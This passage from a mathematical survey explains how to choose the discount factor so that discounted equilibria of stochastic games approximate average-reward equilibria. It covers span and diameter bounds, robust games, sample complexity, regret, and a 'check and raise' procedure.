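| The same, from the largest span | 1,500 | 150,000 |
| To rule out mutual grabbing, from the mixing time | 1,890 | 191,700 |
| The same, from the largest span | 600 | 60,000 |
| The same, from the span against a partner who grabs | 200 | 20,000 |
| At which mutual grabbing really stops being an equilibrium | 11 | 1,001 |

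Using the span instead of the mixing time shortens the required horizon here by a modest factor of about three. In the tug-of-war the improvement is unlimited, because the mixing time is infinite while the span stays bounded. Against any stationary opponent, player 1's best average reply is to rest in X and pull in Y, and the span of its bias equals its average reward, which is at most 1. The transfer bound is therefore $\delta+(1-\gamma)$, and a horizon of 100 rounds is enough for an error of 0.01.

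### When an opponent can make the span grow

The span against a particular opponent is known only after the solver returns a strategy profile. Choosing γ beforehand requires a single upper bound on the span that holds against every stationary opponent, and some games have no such bound.

Suppose player 1 can stay in state X forever and earn 1 per round. In state Y, player 1 can earn 1/2 by resting or 0 by asking to move to X, and player 2 grants the request with probability $w$. For every positive $w$, the best average reward is 1 from both states, but $H=1/w$ because player 1 earns 1 less than that average in each round of waiting. An equilibrium strategy for player 2 may well change with γ. If $w=1-\gamma$, then $(1-\gamma)H=1$ and the bound is useless at every γ.

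Asking until player 2 agrees has a discounted value of $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$, slightly less than the 1/2 from resting. Player 1 therefore rests in Y forever and gives up half the attainable average, however close $\gamma$ is to one. A larger $\gamma$ makes player 1 more patient but lengthens the wait for player 2 to agree in the same proportion. A similar problem arises in the Big Match, where the discounted optimal strategies change at a rate set by the effective horizon.

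### The diameter in games

A finite diameter rules out such opponents. Cravic, Gast and Gaujal (2023), in *Decentralized model-free reinforcement learning in stochastic games with average-reward objective*, study a learner in a two-player zero-sum game and assume that, against any stationary strategy of the opponent, the learner has some way to get from each state to each other state. Their reason is that otherwise the opponent might lock the learner into a bad part of the game before the learner knows enough to avoid it. The assumption gives a finite diameter

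$$D=\max_{s,s'}\ \max_{\nu}\ \min_{\mu}\ T^{(\mu,\nu)}_{s\to s'},$$

where $T$ is the expected travel time, $\mu$ is the learner's strategy and $\nu$ the opponent's. The order matters: the learner may choose a different route against each opponent.

A player who can travel cannot have a large optimal bias. One option from a bad state is to go to the best state and play optimally from there. The journey takes at most $D$ rounds on average, and each costs at most $g^*-r_{\min}$, where $r_{\min}$ is the lowest payoff. Therefore

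$$H\le(g^*-r_{\min})\,D\le2MD .$$

In the Good–Bad game, $D=20$, the lowest payoff is 0, and the best average is at most 1/2, so the sharper bound is 10, which is the true maximum. The looser bound is 30, only slightly better than the mixing time. Neither bound is useful for the chain that keeps returning to its first state.

If at least one player in a zero-sum game can reach any state from any other, whatever the opponent does, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, then the average value is the same from every starting state and both players have optimal stationary strategies. The total discounted values of any two states also differ by at most $D$ at every $\gamma$, or by at most $(1-\gamma)D$ on the normalised scale. Wei, Hong and Lu proved these results in 2017, and Cravic and colleagues restate them.

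This settles how large γ has to be in Vrieze's result for zero-sum games whose average value is the same from every start. A player who uses a discounted optimal strategy earns an average of at least the smallest discounted value, and the opponent can keep that average from exceeding the largest. The average value lies between these two values, which differ by at most $(1-\gamma)D$, so the error in the value and each player's loss from using the discounted strategy are also at most $(1-\gamma)D$. An effective horizon of $D/\varepsilon$ rounds is therefore enough to keep both within $\varepsilon$. Someone who does not know $D$ can solve the game at some γ and compare the discounted values. If they all lie within 0.01 of one another, the error is at most 0.01.

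### How strong the assumption is when every player must satisfy it

With general payoffs, the players no longer share a single game value, so each player needs a bounded span. The natural assumption is that every player can reach every state whatever the others do. Then average-reward equilibria exist by the limit argument. Combining the best-response form with the diameter also gives a rate, with an average gain of at most $\delta+2(1-\gamma)MD$, where $D$ is now the largest of the players' diameters.

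This assumption is demanding, because if every player can always leave, nobody can keep play in one place. The tug-of-war satisfies it with $D=1$, since either player can force a switch. If a switch required both players to pull, either could block it, and $D$ would be infinite for both. A state that can be visited only at the start also makes the diameter infinite, since nobody can return to it. But Cravic and colleagues point out that their results still hold with added states that are transient under all stationary strategies, though the proofs become messier.

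Sometimes the transfer works for a player who cannot travel at all. Suppose player 1 alone controls the transitions. Player 2's deviations then leave $P$, and hence $Q$, unchanged, so the identity $g=Qv_\gamma$ gives

$$g_2^{\sigma}-g_2^{\pi}=Q\,(v_{2,\gamma}^{\sigma}-v_{2,\gamma}^{\pi})\le\delta .$$

In a single-controller game where player 1 controls the transitions, player 2's average gain is no larger than the discounted gain at any γ. Only player 1's deviations involve a discounting error. This error is at most $(1-\gamma)H_1$ if player 1 can reach every state.

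### Uncertain transition probabilities

In *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward*, Roch and Wang extend the transfer to players who guard against the worst case among a set of possible transition rules. The worst-case rule may differ between players with different payoffs, so even a two-player game with opposed payoffs is no longer zero-sum in the usual sense. They assume that the chain is irreducible under every pure profile and every possible transition rule.

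Their transfer theorem sets

$$\gamma=1-\frac{\varepsilon}{D}.$$

For an ε-equilibrium of the discounted robust game, the proof limits the average gain from deviating to 3ε: one ε for the solver and two for the discounting errors. The August 2025 version of the paper defines $D$ as a robust diameter,

$$D=\max_{P}\ \max_{s,s'}\ \min_{\pi}\ \mathbb E\big[T(s'\mid s,\pi,P)\big],$$

with the first maximum over all possible transition rules. In the paper's notation $\pi$ is a joint profile, so this $D$ is the travel time when all the players cooperate.

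The proof has a gap because it uses the bound $|v_\gamma^\pi-g^\pi|\le\varepsilon$ for every profile, taking it from the one-player reduction in *A Reduction Framework for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning under Average Reward* (Roch, Atia and Wang, 2025). According to a footnote, the earlier result concerns the robust optimal span, and $D$ is at least as large. *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (Roch, Atia and Wang, 2026) defines that span as the largest bias span over optimal strategies and their worst-case transition rules. It therefore does not bound the error of an arbitrary profile, which can have a far larger span.

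With a cooperative diameter, the conclusion itself can fail even when the transition probabilities are known. Suppose the players in the slow Good–Bad game can also jump to the other state immediately if both choose to. A player who tries to jump alone grabs in Good and waits in Bad. All payoffs are divided by 1.5 so that they lie between 0 and 1. The players can reach either state in one round by cooperating, so $D=1$, and for $\varepsilon=0.001$ the rule gives $\gamma=0.999$. Mutual grabbing, with neither player ever trying to jump, is still an exact discounted equilibrium at this $\gamma$, because the effective horizon of 1,000 rounds is just below the threshold of 1,001. Yet a player who switches to restraint gains 0.011 per round on average, more than three times the guaranteed bound of 0.003. Slowing the game further can make this ratio arbitrarily large.

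The same example violates the intermediate bound. Under mutual restraint, the discounted value from Good exceeds the average by 0.167, but the proof's bound on this difference is 0.001.

By the best-response argument, the theorem holds if $D$ measures how long each player needs to get from one state to another when both the opponents and the transition rule are as unfavourable as possible. Let $P$ be the transition rule that minimises the average reward of the profile $\pi$, and let $Q$ be the long-run matrix of $P$. The worst-case discounted payoff of $\pi$ is at most its discounted payoff under $P$, so its worst-case average reward is at least the long-run average, under $Q$, of its worst-case discounted payoffs. The rest of the proof works with the robust optimality equation, which Roch and Wang show is solvable under their irreducibility assumption. Each player's average gain is then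 at most $\delta+(1-\gamma)D$, which is 2ε for $\delta=\varepsilon$ and their choice of γ. In the slow game with joint jumps, the corrected diameter is 2,000, so $\varepsilon=0.001$ requires a horizon of two million rounds instead of a thousand.

Roch and Wang also report an experiment with 20 states and five actions, in which a small group of states gives high rewards, a larger group gives low rewards, and play tends to remain within a group. They computed equilibria at discount factors from 0.5 to 0.99 and compared player 1's worst-case average reward with the reward from an algorithm designed for the average criterion. As one would expect, the discounted equilibria did worse, and the difference shrank as γ approached one. The experiment does not test the transfer theorem, which limits the gain from deviating, because player 1 can earn less in one equilibrium than in another without anyone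 having a reason to deviate from either.

Where the robust transfer holds, uncertainty may lengthen the horizon only slightly. Suppose the players in the original Good–Bad game know only that the probability of returning from Bad is between 0.04 and 0.06. Each player plans for 0.04, restraint remains dominant, and the best worst-case average falls from 1/2 to 4/9. The largest span rises from 10 to 11.1, so with an exact solver the horizon for $\varepsilon=0.01$ rises from 1,000 rounds to 1,111.

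## Choosing the discount factor when the game must be learned, 2017–2026

The horizons computed so far apply only when the game is known. When a learner must estimate the transition probabilities from data, γ also affects how much data is needed. A γ closer to one reduces the approximation error but makes the discounted game harder to learn, because a small error in the estimated transition probabilities distorts the estimated payoff over more rounds.

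### The price of a long horizon for one player

Theorists usually count the samples a learner needs from a generative model, a simulator that takes any state and action and returns a random next state. The learner knows the payoffs, which lie between 0 and 1. The counts below are simulator calls per state–action pair and omit constants and logarithms unless shown.

A one-player discounted problem requires about $1/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon_\gamma^2)$ calls, where $\varepsilon_\gamma$ is the permitted error in the unnormalised total discounted payoff. The third power comes from the way errors accumulate over the effective horizon $N=1/(1-\gamma)$. With $n$ samples, the learner misjudges the next state's expected value by about $\sigma/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the next state's value. This error recurs in each of the $N$ rounds. Over these rounds the variances $\sigma^2$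 add up to the variance of the total payoff, which is at most about $N^2$, so a typical $\sigma$ is at most about $\sqrt N$. The errors then add up to at most about $N^{3/2}/\sqrt n$, and setting this equal to $\varepsilon_\gamma$ gives $n=N^3/\varepsilon_\gamma^2$.

Jin and Sidford combined this count with their error bound. An average-reward error of ε permits $\varepsilon_\gamma=\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and $1-\gamma$ has to be of order $\varepsilon/t_{\text{mix}}$. Hence

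$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon_\gamma^2}=\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon^2}\approx\frac{t_{\text{mix}}}{\varepsilon^3}.$$

They also proved that a learner who fixes the number of calls in advance needs at least $t_{\text{mix}}/\varepsilon^2$ calls. With a mixing time of 100 and an error of 0.01, the reduction needs 100 million calls, and the lower bound is 1 million. The best earlier method needed $t_{\text{mix}}^2/\varepsilon^2$ calls, so the reduction needed fewer only when $t_{\text{mix}}$ exceeded $1/\varepsilon$.

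The substitution works only with a solver that can take advantage of a very loose tolerance. The permitted error $\varepsilon_\gamma$ is of order $t_{\text{mix}}$, many times the largest payoff in a single round. Most analyses of discounted solvers covered only errors up to 1 or $\sqrt N$, but Jin and Sidford relied on a 2020 result by Li and colleagues that covered all errors up to $N$. In the same example, a solver that had to reach an accuracy of 1 would need $N^3$, or a trillion, calls.

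### Removing the extra factor of 1/ε

The extra $1/\varepsilon$ comes from the crude bound on the variance, not from discounting itself. The total payoff over $N$ rounds has a variance near $N^2$ only if a few early events determine the payoffs in all later rounds. For example, over 10,000 rounds that each pay 1 or 0, the standard deviation of the total is 5,000 if a single fair coin flip decides every payoff, but only 50 if each round has its own flip.

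Problems with a small span are closer to the second case. Let $H$ again be the span of the optimal bias. Whatever happens within $H$ rounds changes the total by at most about $H$ in those rounds and by at most about $H$ afterwards. Under good play, the total therefore varies roughly like a sum of $N/H$ separate blocks, each with a variance of about $H^2$, which gives $NH$ instead of $N^2$. The typical $\sigma$ falls to $\sqrt H$ and the number of samples to

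$$n\approx\frac{H}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon_\gamma^2}.$$

With $1-\gamma$ of order $\varepsilon/H$ and $\varepsilon_\gamma$ of order $H$, this is $H/\varepsilon^2$, which matches the lower bound.

Zurek and Chen proved this result in 2023 for weakly communicating problems, using $\gamma=1-\varepsilon/(12H)$. Wang, Blanchet and Glynn independently obtained $t_{\text{mix}}/\varepsilon^2$ for problems in which every strategy mixes. Both papers used essentially the same discounted solver as Jin and Sidford but improved the analysis. The variance bound also has to cover the strategy that the learner computes from the estimated model, which may have a much larger span than the optimal one. Zurek and Chen bound this strategy's variance in terms of its own loss, which gives an inequality with the loss on both sides, and then solve for the loss.

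With the new count, the estimation error on the normalised scale is $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon_\gamma\approx\sqrt{H/n}$, which no longer depends on γ. Once the horizon exceeds $H$, lengthening it further requires no additional samples to leading order, although it still takes more computing time.

### The 2026 bounds

Some logarithms remained. The discounted bounds contained the logarithm of the effective horizon, and because the reduction uses longer horizons for smaller errors, this factor grew with the amount of data. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, removed it in November 2026. For $S$ states, $A$ actions per state, $n$ samples per pair and a failure probability δ, they set

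$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}=\sqrt{\frac{nH}{L}},\qquad L=\log\frac{8SA}{\delta},$$

and prove that the learner's average reward is within $802\sqrt{HL/n}$ of the best. The formula for γ makes the discounting error $(1-\gamma)H$ equal to $\sqrt{HL/n}$, the order of the estimation error. A lower bound of the same order, for learners who fix their sample sizes in advance, settles the number of samples up to a constant factor.

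That constant is large, and Zurek and Chen did not try to optimise it. With $H=10$, 100 state–action pairs and a failure probability of 5 per cent, the theorem guarantees an error of 0.01 only with at least about 620 billion samples per pair. The theorem shows how the required data grow with $H$ and ε, but it is not a guide to the sample size needed for a particular problem.

The old logarithm came from the dependence between the estimated transition probabilities and the estimated value function. Let $\hat P_{sa}$ and $P_{sa}$ be the estimated and true transition probabilities after action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\hat V$ be the value function of the estimated model. The proof has to bound $(\hat P_{sa}-P_{sa})\hat V$, but $\hat V$ depends on the same samples as $\hat P_{sa}$, so the usual inequalities for independent samples do not apply. In 2020 Agarwal and colleagues avoided this dependence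 by replacing state $s$ with an absorbing state with fixed total value $u$. The resulting value function $V^{(u)}$ does not use the samples from $s$, and for the right $u$ it equals $\hat V$. Because the right $u$ depends on the data, their proof had to cover a grid of candidates that became finer as the horizon grew.

Zurek and Chen use two points instead of a grid. They define

$$\varphi(u)=\frac{u-r(s,a)}{\gamma}-P_{sa}V^{(u)},$$

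which measures how far $u$ is from satisfying the true value equation for the pair. If the estimated optimal strategy uses $a$ in $s$, then at the right $u$ this quantity equals the error that the proof has to bound. It also increases with $u$, because raising $u$ by one raises $V^{(u)}$ by at most one. If two numbers chosen without the samples from $(s,a)$ lie on either side of the right $u$, the values of φ at those numbers therefore bound the error from both sides. If the strategy does not use $a$ in $s$, deleting the action leaves $\hat V$ unchanged and removes the dependence.

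The same reduction now covers a single player who guards against the worst case among several transition rules. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) bases the reduction on a robust span, defined as the smallest span among the solutions of the robust optimality equation. The difference between this span and the ordinary one can be arbitrarily large, so a γ that suits the estimated transition probabilities may be much too low for the robust problem.

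### Learning while playing a zero-sum game

A learner without a simulator has to gather data by playing, so the payoffs it loses while learning count. In a zero-sum game, the usual measure of this loss is regret, which is the value of the game times the number of rounds $T$, minus the learner's total payoff. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per round tends to zero. The value is a modest benchmark, because a learner can earn it without exploiting an opponent's mistakes. Sublinear regret is impossible in general if the benchmark is instead the best reply to an opponent whose strategy changes arbitrarily.

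In 2017, Wei, Hong and Lu gave an algorithm that works directly with the average reward. It estimates the transition probabilities and plans for the most favourable game consistent with the data. The algorithm's regret is of order $T^{2/3}$ if the learner can get from any state to any other against every stationary opponent. A later algorithm based on posterior sampling has regret of order $\sqrt T$, but only on average over a prior distribution of games.

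Cravic and colleagues replaced the average-reward game with a discounted one, so the learner does not have to estimate the transition probabilities. It keeps an optimistic estimate of the total discounted payoff for each state and pair of actions. In every round it solves the one-round game formed by the current state's estimates, plays its equilibrium strategy, and observes the opponent's action, the payoff and the next state. It then updates the estimate for that state and pair of actions, adding a bonus that shrinks with each visit. The learner must be given $T$ and an upper bound $D$ on the diameter in advance.

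Discounting with effective horizon $N$ changes the value by at most $D/N$ per round, or $DT/N$ over $T$ rounds. Learning the discounted game adds about $12D\sqrt{SABNT\log(2T^2)}$ to the expected regret, where $A$ and $B$ are the numbers of actions available to the two players. The two terms grow at the same rate when $N$ is proportional to $T^{1/3}$, and the expected regret is then of order $T^{2/3}$.

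The guarantee for a single run is weaker. Because the opponent may play badly, the proof can bound the errors in the optimistic estimates only by $N$. These errors are multiplied by random fluctuations in the players' choices, and the products cancel in expectation but can add up to about $N\sqrt T$ on a given run. Balancing this against $DT/N$ gives $N$ proportional to $T^{1/4}$ and regret of order $T^{3/4}$ with high probability. For a trillion rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, this rule gives a horizon of about 1,000 rounds, compared with about 10,000 under the previous rule.

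The constants matter here too. Substituting the recommended horizon into the theorem for expected regret gives a leading term of

$$13\,D\,\big(SAB\log(2T^2)\big)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3},$$

although the corollary in the paper omits the factor of 13. For a zero-sum game with two states, two actions per player and a diameter of 20, the bound on the loss per round falls below 1, the largest possible loss, only after more than six billion rounds.

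The exponent 2/3 is a property of the learning method and not of discounting. Suppose that learning costs $N^c\sqrt T$. Balancing this against $T/N$ gives

$$N=T^{\frac{1}{2+2c}},\qquad \text{regret}\approx T^{\,1-\frac{1}{2+2c}} .$$

The exponent is 2/3 for $c=1/2$ and 3/4 for $c=1$. If the regret from learning does not grow with the horizon, $c$ is zero and the total regret is of order $\sqrt T$, the best possible. The comparison in *Regret Analysis of Average-Reward Unichain MDPs via an Actor-Critic Approach* (Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2025) shows that discounted methods for one player have already reached this order.

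### How many samples for an approximate equilibrium?

There seems to be no published sample bound for average-reward equilibria of general zero-sum games with a simulator, but substitution gives one. For discounted zero-sum games, *Model-Based Multi-Agent RL in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (2020) obtains the one-player count $1/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon_\gamma^2)$ for each combination of a state and a pair of actions. With the choices of γ and $\varepsilon_\gamma$ above, an average-reward ε-equilibrium therefore takes about

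$$\frac{t_{\text{mix}}}{\varepsilon^3}\quad\text{samples per combination,}$$

or $D/\varepsilon^3$ if the diameter is the known quantity. This holds if the solver's guarantee extends to errors as large as $t_{\text{mix}}$. If it stops at $\sqrt N$, as in the one-player analysis by Agarwal and colleagues, a learner with $t_{\text{mix}}>1/\varepsilon$ has to solve the discounted game more accurately than necessary, and the count becomes $t_{\text{mix}}^2/\varepsilon^2$. The variance argument that removed the extra $1/\varepsilon$ for one player might do the same here, but it would have to control the span against opponents whose strategies depend on the data.

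The number of action combinations can be a larger obstacle than the horizon. With ten players and two actions each, every state has 1,024 action profiles. In a zero-sum game, a learner who collects the data before seeing the payoffs needs a number of samples that grows with the product of the two players' action counts, but one who knows the payoffs might need a number that grows only with their sum. *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model* (2022) achieves growth proportional to the sum in games with a fixed number of rounds, for zero-sum equilibria and for coarse correlated equilibria with many players. The learner has to choose samples adaptively, whereas with one player it is often enough to sample every state-action pair equally, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. But the resulting strategies depend on the round number,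 so the transfer to the average reward does not apply to them.

For general payoffs, *Robustness and sample complexity of model-based MARL for general-sum Markov games* (2021) gives an upper bound on the samples needed for each state and action profile that is proportional to $1/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon_\gamma^2)$. The same substitution turns this into $t_{\text{mix}}^2/\varepsilon^4$. In one simulated game, the general formula required 11.1 million samples and a bound fitted to that game required 833,348, but a thousand simulated runs suggested that even fewer would be enough. The analysis assumes that the learner can solve the estimated game exactly, which is PPAD-hard in general.

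Players who learn independently need more plays. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, study players who see only their own feedback and share no random signals. After $T$ plays of a game with $N$ rounds, the error of their method is of order $T^{-3/(3N+1)}$. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 takes about $10^{10}$ plays with ten rounds and $10^{100}$ with a hundred. At a fixed γ, the number of plays needed is quasi-polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, because the players can ignore rounds beyond a horizon that grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$. The reduction needs a horizon proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, which makes such a method unusable. Under a standard assumption about the hardness of PPAD problems, they also show that no polynomial-time method of this kind exists at any fixed γ for errors that shrink polynomially.

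### When the mixing time or the span is unknown

Most of these rules for γ require the mixing time, the span or the diameter, which a learner rarely knows. The mixing time is especially hard to estimate because it is a maximum over all stationary profiles, including ones that nobody would play. Estimating the span requires learning about rare events that may determine the best strategy.

Suppose a player can rest in state X for a payoff of 1/2, or pull a lever that pays nothing but occasionally moves the player to state Y, where every round pays 1. The span is 1,000 if the lever works once in a thousand pulls, and a million if it works once in a million. The best average is 1 in both cases, but a discounting player pulls the lever only if the effective horizon exceeds roughly the span. After 500 unsuccessful pulls, the learner cannot tell the two cases apart, because a lever that works once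 in a thousand pulls fails 500 times in a row with probability 0.61.

Overestimating the span is much less harmful than underestimating it. The 2026 theorem holds for any upper bound on the span, and a bound 100 times too large weakens the guarantee by only a factor of ten, but the theorem gives no guarantee if the value used is below the true span.

*Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) compares the regret a single player can achieve with and without knowing the span $H$. With a fixed number of states and actions, a learner who knows $H$ can achieve regret of order $\sqrt{HT}+H$. Without this knowledge, any algorithm whose leading term is optimal has a second term that grows at least as fast as $H^2$. The leading term therefore dominates after about $H$ rounds if the learner knows $H$, but only after about $H^3$ rounds otherwise, or 100 rounds versus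 a million when $H=100$.

Not knowing the span hurts performance less when the learner has a simulator. An earlier algorithm by Zurek and Chen uses a statistical test to choose among about $\log n$ discount factors, and performs almost as well as a learner who knows the span. Combined with their latest bounds, it would lose only a factor of order $\log\log n$.

A learner can also skip discounting and find the best average-reward strategy of the estimated model, breaking ties by the bias. This direct plug-in method needs neither γ nor any prior knowledge, and Zurek and Chen prove that its loss is at most

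$$54\sqrt{\frac{D\log(24S^3A/\delta)}{n}} .$$

But the diameter $D$ can be far larger than the span, as in the chain that keeps returning to its first state. An example in one of their earlier papers shows that the span cannot generally replace $D$ in this bound when $n$ is much smaller than $D$.

### Check and raise

If the game is known, the players can find a suitable γ with a three-step procedure that repeats the test of average gains at longer and longer horizons.

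1. Solve the discounted game at a moderate γ, for instance with an effective horizon of five rounds.
2. For each player, hold the other strategies fixed and compute the best average-reward reply from every starting state. Linear programming does this in polynomial time.
3. If no player gains more than ε, stop. Otherwise double the effective horizon and repeat.

A profile that passes is an average-reward ε-equilibrium by definition, whatever γ produced it and however slowly the game mixes. Let $M$ be the half-range. If $t_{\text{mix}}$ is finite and the solver's normalised error is at most $\varepsilon/3$, Lemma 19 of Jin and colleagues ensures that the procedure stops before the horizon reaches twice $9Mt_{\text{mix}}/\varepsilon$, or at the first solve if that bound is below five rounds. The procedure does not require knowing $t_{\text{mix}}$. Because the horizon doubles each time, the horizons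 sum to less than twice the last one.

In the Good–Bad game with $\varepsilon=0.01$, an exact solver may return mutual grabbing at horizons of five and ten rounds. Mutual grabbing fails the test because a player who switches to restraint gains 1/60. At a horizon of 20 rounds, the solver can return only mutual restraint, which passes. The rule based on the mixing time would have started with a horizon of 4,725 rounds. In the slow version, the procedure stops after at most nine solves, at a horizon of no more than 1,280 rounds instead of 479,250.

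The procedure is useful only when there are at least two players, since with one player the second step already solves the average-reward problem. It also needs a limit on the horizon. In the Big Match, at every γ, player 2 can gain 1/2 by deviating, so without a limit the procedure would run forever. Even the enormous horizons in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* would not help, because they guarantee only the value. So the players cannot tell from a failed test whether a longer horizon would help.

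If the game has to be learned, a profile that passes the test in the estimated game may fail in the true one, so the learner can check it with a second set of samples. To test player $i$, the learner draws the other players' actions from the proposed profile, passes all the players' actions to the simulator, and treats the result as a sample from player $i$'s one-player problem. Estimating the average reward of player $i$'s best reply to within ε takes about $H_i/\varepsilon^2$ samples for each of player $i$'s state–action pairs by the one-player bounds, where $H_i$ is the span in that problem. Estimating the average reward of the profile itself takes additional samples. Testing can therefore require far fewer samples than learning the whole game, which needs data on every combination of actions.

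### Learning the average reward directly

Some researchers avoid discounting altogether. Their main argument is that the known guarantees for discounted policy gradient methods get much worse as γ approaches one. These methods, which suit games with too many states to list, change the probabilities in a stationary strategy in small steps, each in the direction that increases the estimated payoff. Ganesh and Aggarwal calculated what happens when the reduction sets $1-\gamma$ proportional to ε, with errors measured on the normalised scale.

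| Discounted method | Samples for the discounted problem | Samples for the average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Basic policy gradient | $(1-\gamma)^{-2}\varepsilon^{-3}$ | $\varepsilon^{-5}$ |
| Natural policy gradient | $(1-\gamma)^{-4}\varepsilon^{-3}$ | $\varepsilon^{-7}$ |
| Accelerated natural policy gradient | $(1-\gamma)^{-4}\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ |

The accelerated method needs the fewest samples as ε shrinks at a fixed γ, but the basic one needs fewer after the reduction. Even $\varepsilon^{-5}$ samples is far more than the optimal $\varepsilon^{-2}$, and corresponds to regret of order $T^{4/5}$. The discounted versions also must restart play from a chosen distribution of states, which is impossible in many real systems.

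Ganesh and Aggarwal's own method estimates the average reward and its gradient from one continuing run, and its regret is of order $\sqrt T$ in unichain problems with one player. The chain does not need to mix, because the method averages over long batches of rounds. The average distribution over $t$ rounds is within a constant times $1/t$ of the long-run distribution, even if play alternates between states forever.

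For several players, direct methods have guarantees in average-reward Markov potential games. These games have a potential, a function of the strategy profile that changes by the same amount as a player's average reward when only that player changes strategy. Players who each follow the gradient of their own average reward are therefore all performing gradient ascent on the potential. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) proved in *Provable Policy Gradient Methods for Average-Reward Markov Potential Games* that players who know their exact gradients reach an ε-equilibrium in a number of steps proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. If they have to estimate the gradients from play, they need about $1/\varepsilon^5$ samples.

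In the Good–Bad game, each player's average reward rises whenever they grab less often, so small gradient steps lead to mutual restraint from any starting profile, with no γ to choose and no risk of ending at mutual grabbing. But Cheng and colleagues' theorem does not cover this game, because it has no potential. In a game with a potential, when players change strategy one at a time and end where they started, the gains to whoever changes at each step add up to zero. Here, if the first player switches to grabbing, the second switches from restraint to grabbing half the time, and then each switches back in the same order, those gains add up to −1/96.

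Slow games remain a problem for methods that avoid γ. Cheng and colleagues assume that every profile makes the chain irreducible and aperiodic, and their sample bound contains the ninth power of a mixing coefficient. This coefficient is 10 for the transition probabilities of the Good–Bad game and 1,000 for the slow version, so a bound of this form would grow by a factor of $10^{18}$, while the horizon in the reduction grows by a factor of about 100. The bound also contains the seventh power of the number of states. Both powers may reflect the proof more than the method.

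The poor exponents in the table have a similar explanation. Ganesh and Aggarwal note that most analyses of discounted policy gradients treat $1/(1-\gamma)$ as a constant and do little to reduce its power. According to Cheng and colleagues, the standard bound on how sharply a gradient can change grows as $1/(1-\gamma)^3$ in a discounted problem, which forces tiny steps when γ is close to one. Unlike the average-reward bound, this bound does not use mixing. A sharper analysis of essentially the same solver removed an extra factor of $1/\varepsilon$ from Jin and Sidford's reduction, but no one has yet done a comparable analysis for discounted policy gradients.

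For one player with a simulator and a known span, the discounted method has the better guarantee, because its loss depends on the span while the loss of direct plug-in depends on the diameter. Direct methods currently have stronger guarantees for a learner who cannot restart play or must use policy gradients. In games with general payoffs and no potential, finding a stationary equilibrium is computationally hard with either approach, but the average-reward test in the second step of check and raise works equally well for a profile from either.
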